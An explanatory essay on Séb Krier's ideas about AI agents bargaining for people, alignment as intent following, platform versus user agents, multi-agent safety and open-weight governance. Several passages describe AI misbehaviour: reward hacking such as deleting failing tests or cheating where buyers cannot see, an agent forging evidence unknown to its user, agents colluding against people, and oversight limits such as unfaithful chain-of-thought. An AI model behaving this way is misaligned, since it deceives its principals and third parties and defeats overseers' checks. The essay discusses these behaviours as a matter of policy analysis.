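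He would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people harmed by the block, such as tenants who face higher rents. Their agents could calculate the losses and claim compensation. This would include people whom planning disputes usually overlook. It would also weaken the homeowners' original right, because they would have to pay to block a project.

### When one side has a better agent

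Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small test of what happens when people bargain through agents of different quality. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled on Slack without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference, or that only one of the all-Opus versions would count. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. People then swapped the actual goods.

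People represented by Opus, the better model, got better terms than people represented by Haiku. In the mixed markets, they completed about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

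Fradkin pointed out that the participants were volunteers from one company, trading things they were often glad to be rid of. The stakes were low and nobody was trying to cheat. Still, Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, so the model itself probably caused the gap in completed deals. The result is uncomfortable because the people who lost out didn't notice.

Krier replied that everyone was probably still better off with an agent than without one, and that the advantage of a better model may shrink as models improve. He said Elon Musk has the same phone as everyone else. But phones don't compete with each other, whereas two agents may have to divide a fixed gain. Each extra dollar for one side then comes from the other, so even a small difference in skill can matter.

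If inequality persists, Krier suggests that governments or philanthropists fund agents through vouchers, as Sweden does for schools. He proposes generous credits for voting, legal representation and healthcare choices, and none for disputes over garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could get a basic allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as essential. Vouchers could narrow the gap that Project Deal found, provided they bought agents as good as those the rich use, but they would not give poor households more money to bid with.

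### Effort that carries information

Some of the effort that agents would save is useful. A reader of the essay gave job applications as an example. The time it takes to write a careful application shows an employer that the applicant is interested. Once AI can customise a thousand applications with almost no effort, employers get more applications and learn less from each.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) raise this as one of their main reservations about AI agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter whose co-authors include Fradkin. They share Krier's premise that agents could drastically cut transaction costs, but concentrate on shopping, hiring and online platforms. There they expect easier searches and better matches, but also congestion and firms that make their prices harder to compare. The chapter leaves open whether people would be better off overall. It predicts that platforms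 will restore the lost signals by charging for some actions, such as posting on social media.

Charging for allergy claims would also fit Krier's approach. He complains that an airline can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild inconvenience, so it makes one rule for everybody. If agents can claim an allergy for free, the airline still can't tell the difference. A fee would discourage frivolous claims, but it would also deter some poor passengers with serious allergies. A doctor's certificate would work better, and getting one is also a transaction cost.

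Shahidi and colleagues also ask who controls the agent. They compare an agent that a platform supplies to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent is convenient and works well on the platform, but it may steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. An agent that users bring themselves is more likely to follow their wishes, but platforms can restrict its access. Krier's argument depends on people having the second kind, which acts as their loyal advocate. He liked the distinction when he discussed it with Fradkin, but was unsure whether one agent would serve a person everywhere.

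They add that an agent needs to know much less to sell a house than to buy one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about schools, light, commuting and dozens of other things. Krier seems to feel the same about music, since he said he would let an agent sell his records but not buy records for him.

### Rulers and citizens

Private bargains need someone to enforce them, and nobody outside the state can enforce a bargain with the state. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can promise not to seize people's gains and later break that promise. Krier replies that public records of prices and deals would make theft and bribery more visible, and that automated audits could catch corruption. These tools would help where courts and voters can already punish officials, but much less where a ruler can switch off the audits. Under Krier's proposal,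 the state would still enforce contracts and would have sole charge of dangers that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as engineered pandemics.

Benzell raised a different worry, using the example of "Managed Democracy" in the video game *Helldivers 2*, where citizens fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm works out the best policy for them. Krier called the extreme version very undesirable. He brought up the philosopher Michael Sandel, who argues that markets can crowd out other values, and said that reciprocity, being a good neighbour and taking part in civic life were worth preserving. He wants people to choose where to use an agent. He gave the example of his local council. He doesn't attend its meetings anyway, so an agent could tell him about a planned road and ask whether he wanted to register a view.

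That is a modest use, and it could bring more people into local politics. The essay goes much further, describing agents that deliberate continuously on citizens' behalf and coordinate with millions of others to find compromises. Krier says this would still need limits, but the further it went, the closer it would come to the game. People often form their views by arguing with neighbours, and an agent that reports the preferences they already have would let them skip those arguments.

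### From the essay to a public experiment

Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he hadn't really thought about timelines. He could see agents managing calendars well within a couple of years, but expected bargaining over noise to take longer, since councils would have to adopt the system and residents would have to trust it. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, gives further reasons to expect delay. Agents might negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than anyone could understand. Somebody would still have to sign it, which raises the legal question of whether to hold that person to terms they couldn't read.

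ARIA, a British government research agency, is already paying for work on the technical side. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026), the founding document of a programme on secure cooperation between agents, cites Krier's essay and borrows its example of a delivery vehicle, noting that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. Krier thanks Alex Obadia, one of the document's two writers, for comments on the essay, so the programme is better evidence of Krier's influence than of independent agreement. *Scaling Trust* also lists risks, including that agents might collude against people and that unequal access might worsen inequality.

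The programme has nearly £50 million. ARIA plans to open an arena in early 2027. It will be a physical site in Britain where agents run small businesses, make payments and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding ways to break the agents, a kind of testing that Project Deal did not include.

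## Who should control AI agents: users, companies and the state

Bargaining through agents works only if each agent does what its principal wants, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by alignment. Krier dislikes that word and prefers "intent following", which he thinks current models are generally pretty good at. He told Benzell and Fradkin that people call a system misaligned whenever it does something they don't like, and that nobody writes down beforehand what the aligned behaviour would be.

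### Why he worries more about misuse

The books that drew Krier to the field in 2017 had many stories about wishes that go wrong, like that of King Midas. In one, a robot told to clean a room puts the baby in the bin. Krier argues that such fears came from the AI systems of the time, which learned to play simple games by pursuing a single goal. Developers don't build language models that way, and a model that has learned from human writing probably understands that cleaning a room doesn't include throwing away the baby. He accepts that models still game their tests and behave in ways their developers did not expect, but he thinks researchers are making progress on both problems.

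Krier switched from "instruction following" to "intent following" when Benzell brought up the monkey's paw, which grants wishes literally, with horrible results. An agent that follows intent has to work out what its principal meant, which may include wishes the principal never mentioned. He imagined a man who doesn't want his colleagues to dislike him. The man's agent could wait for orders, or it could tell him to log off Twitter and take a shower. Krier found the second kind of help interesting but noted that it gets close to nudging, which is itself controversial.

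He doubts that a sufficiently capable system must acquire aims of its own, such as self-preservation. He said that some ways of training AI might produce such drives, but he thinks they are unlikely to be a core feature of today's models. He conceded that this is hard to prove, since a sceptic can always reply that the model is hiding them.

Krier worries more about misuse. A model that follows intent perfectly will also follow a criminal's intent. He therefore assumes that some people will train or order agents to do harm, and he wants laws, norms and technical protocols to discourage and punish this, as they do with people, rather than relying on every AI being "pure-hearted".

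In his bargaining essay, Krier compares trying to solve alignment with asking, after the invention of writing, how to make sure that everything people write is true. No engineer could guarantee that, so societies rely on institutions to sort truth from error. The comparison is fair about guarantees, but an agent can empty a bank account before anybody checks, whereas a false book has no effect until somebody reads it. Institutions that deal with agents will therefore have less time to correct mistakes.

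### Law, provider and user

Krier thinks an AI agent should follow its user's wishes within the terms set by the company that provides it, and that those terms should stay within the law.

In an example that is not Krier's, a tenant tells her agent to get her £900 deposit back from her landlord. The law lets the agent quote the lease and threaten to go to court, but forbids it to forge photographs of a clean kitchen. If the provider also bans its agents from posting reviews of private individuals, the agent won't post an honest review of the landlord, even though that would be legal, and a tenant who wants one posted has to find another provider.

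Within those limits, the agent follows her wishes. She needs the money by Friday and wants a good reference, so she would rather accept £800 and stay on good terms than get £900 after a feud. An agent that followed her intent would therefore settle, even though following only her instruction would mean holding out for the full £900.

Krier thinks existing law already covers most of the crimes an agent could help with, but he accepts that it has gaps. Fraud, for instance, generally requires a guilty mind. If the agent forges the photographs without telling the tenant, she did not intend to deceive anyone, and a court may not recognise the agent as having a mind. Someone would have to decide how to divide the blame among her, the provider and the company that built the model.

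The provider's layer depends on competition. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, because switching will be very easy and because, unlike a social network, an agent doesn't become much less useful when your friends use a different one. But an agent that has spent five years learning a user's preferences is hard to replace unless the user can transfer what it has learned. Krier says users should have complete control over the profile their agent builds, but this would make switching easy only if rival agents could read the profile.

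Users also need to be able to tell when an agent is serving them badly. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse terms but rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

### What competition does about cheating

Krier argues that markets create good incentives to fix many of the remaining technical faults. One is reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of success instead of doing the job. A coding agent might delete a failing test rather than fix the program. "No company or person wants a reward hacking agent," he writes. On Technologik he adds that faster AI research should make models safer as well as more capable, because better engineering contributes to both.

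That incentive is strongest for faults that customers can see. If the agent deletes the failing test and the program then crashes, the buyer complains or leaves, but if the program seems to work, the buyer may never find out. A developer that responds only to complaints may therefore end up with a model that cheats in ways that are harder to see.

Developers can inspect their models in ways customers can't. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that researchers had made progress on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This works only while the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning, and buyers can't easily tell which developers check carefully. Outside inspectors could, and relying on them would fit Krier's emphasis on institutions better than leaving the problem to buyers.

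Competition also does little to protect people who aren't the customer, because plenty of customers might like an agent that cheats somebody else for them. If the tenant's agent fools the landlord, she gets her £900 and recommends the provider to her friends. Krier would recognise this as an externality. He accepts that market forces won't always be enough to govern agents, and here the landlord needs legal protection.

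### Agents that are safe alone and dangerous together

Krier and four other Google DeepMind researchers wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes the "patchwork AGI hypothesis" that general intelligence may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is an AGI alone. Tyler Cowen recommended it in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* as "some of the most important work of our time".

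The paper illustrates the idea with a financial report. One agent takes the job and assigns a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. A network of agents with enough different skills might eventually do most of what people can do. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced better software for dividing up the work.

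Developers usually test one model at a time, before they release it. A patchwork AGI might have no release date and no single developer, so nobody would have the job of testing it. Testing each agent separately could also miss problems that arise from how the agents interact. The authors cite research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating with each other. When thousands of agents contribute to a harm, it is also hard to work out who is responsible.

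The paper proposes four layers of protection. Agents would trade in a controlled market with limited links to the outside world, identities traceable to a legal owner, and automatic halts if activity surged. Each agent would have to meet safety standards to enter. Human overseers and monitoring software would look for collusion and for clusters of agents that suddenly gain new abilities. Governments and insurers would deal with liability, compensation and excessive concentrations of power. For high-risk jobs, an agent might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

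The authors recognise that such layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. If they all miss the same attacks, that rises to one in ten. Such shared failures are a real possibility if the traders, the monitors and the AI judges all run on the same few models.

The paper reports no experiments and says that many of its measures still need to be developed. It also raises a problem for Krier's argument about markets, which is that careful agents may lose business to reckless ones because safety checks cost money and slow an agent down. It suggests safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but acknowledges that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

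Krier and his co-authors also call for more central control in the paper than he does in his essay. In the essay, he describes millions of people and their agents as a "massive parallel experiment" that keeps correcting itself. In the paper, they want a central register of agents, monitoring rules that the agents can't see, and the power to pause nearly all activity. They warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture these controls.

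### What only the state can do

In the essay, Krier wants the state to guarantee the framework in which agents bargain by defining property rights, enforcing contracts, running the criminal courts and protecting constitutional rights. If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay residents a clean-air fee and the company then refuses, the residents need a court to enforce the agreement.

The state would also forbid risks that nobody can put a price on. Krier's examples are engineered pandemics and "easy nukes", an imagined discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation. Someone who plans to release a pathogen does not want to bargain and could not compensate the victims, who might number in the millions. Krier regards this as violence, and protecting citizens from violence is the state's first duty.

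Krier's position is less clear on a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to make vaccines. The work exposes everyone to a small chance of disaster, but it may also save many lives. A ban would mean losing the vaccines, and the laboratory can't negotiate with everyone it puts at risk. Governments can license and inspect such laboratories, but Krier's essay does not discuss where licensing would fit between bargaining and prohibition.

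Krier rejects a government monopoly over the AI laboratories. People who compare AGI to a weapon of mass destruction tend to conclude that one authority should control it. He thinks they repeat the central planner's mistake, because no authority knows what millions of people want, and special interests tend to capture those that try to plan for them. He adds that if everyone depended on a single AGI, its failure would be catastrophic. He also rejects the free-for-all that some libertarians and accelerationists favour, because without a state nobody would enforce the agents' contracts or stop a bioterrorist.

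There are many options in between, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, proposed one in July 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The industry would fund it, and it would answer to the American government. Krier's essays don't rule this out, but he is less drawn to slowing down. On Technologik he writes that the case for using AI to speed up alignment research is at least as strong as the case for gaining time to do that research by hand.

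### His record on particular laws

Krier has said little publicly about specific AI laws. He mentioned SB 53 and federal pre-emption to Benzell and Fradkin as examples of what his team has to respond to, without taking a side on either. He takes no position on the EU AI Act or SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, in that conversation or in his essays on bargaining and self-improvement.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and its identity checks on cloud customers. SB 53 is less demanding and lets companies work out the details as they establish good practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that modest state laws of this kind had passed while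 the strictest proposals had failed.

Krier discussed AGI governance with Daniel Faggella on 15 November 2024 in The Trajectory's *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff*. Faggella asks guests in the series to rate the subject's importance from one to ten and say what regulators should do now, but the show notes don't include Krier's answers.

In his essays, Krier argues for starting from existing law, filling gaps where necessary and getting courts and regulators to use AI themselves. A reader can't infer from these positions whether he would have signed SB 1047.

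In the bargaining essay, he comes closest to a position on open models when he remarks that many more businesses and developers can now customise and modify models through cloud services, which he counts as healthy competition. But a cloud company can still cut off a customer who misuses a model, which nobody can do once the customer has downloaded it.

### When there is no provider

Suppose the tenant's agent runs on a model she has downloaded and altered. Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate, according to CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. No company will notice that her agent is forging photographs or close her account. Forgery is still illegal, but any legal action will probably come only after the event, if at all, so the landlord's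 best protection is to have taken his own photographs.

That may be good enough for a deposit, but it is much less reassuring for a hospital's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months they could also pose far more serious biological and nuclear threats.

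Some outside defences don't depend on who runs the model. Hospitals can fix security flaws in their software before attackers find them, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order. The register of agents that Tomašev and colleagues propose would let a marketplace turn away any agent without a known owner. That would help against fraudulent traders, but not against hackers who attack a hospital without joining a marketplace.

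Krier expects more cyber incidents in the short run and better defences over time, as happened with spam. This pattern is plausible for hacking, because most victims survive an attack and can learn from it, but it fits pandemics poorly, because the first successful attack could kill millions. The state would have to act earlier to prevent such an attack, for instance by controlling dangerous materials or restricting which models developers may release.

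*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release more capable models openly once they have shown that doing so is safe, and withhold or restrict them when there is a credible threat of misuse. This would give the provider one last chance to prevent harm before anyone downloads the model. But a rule in one country does not bind developers elsewhere, and CFG notes that Chinese models dominate the field of open models.

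Restricting open models would sacrifice benefits that matter to Krier's scheme in particular. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, expected that if the developer of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, released its weights, the release would spread AI that nobody could control but also set off a boom in entrepreneurship. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open models, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate their benefits. A downloaded model can also give its user an agent that no company can later withdraw or quietly turn against her, an assurance that Krier wants and no provider can promise.
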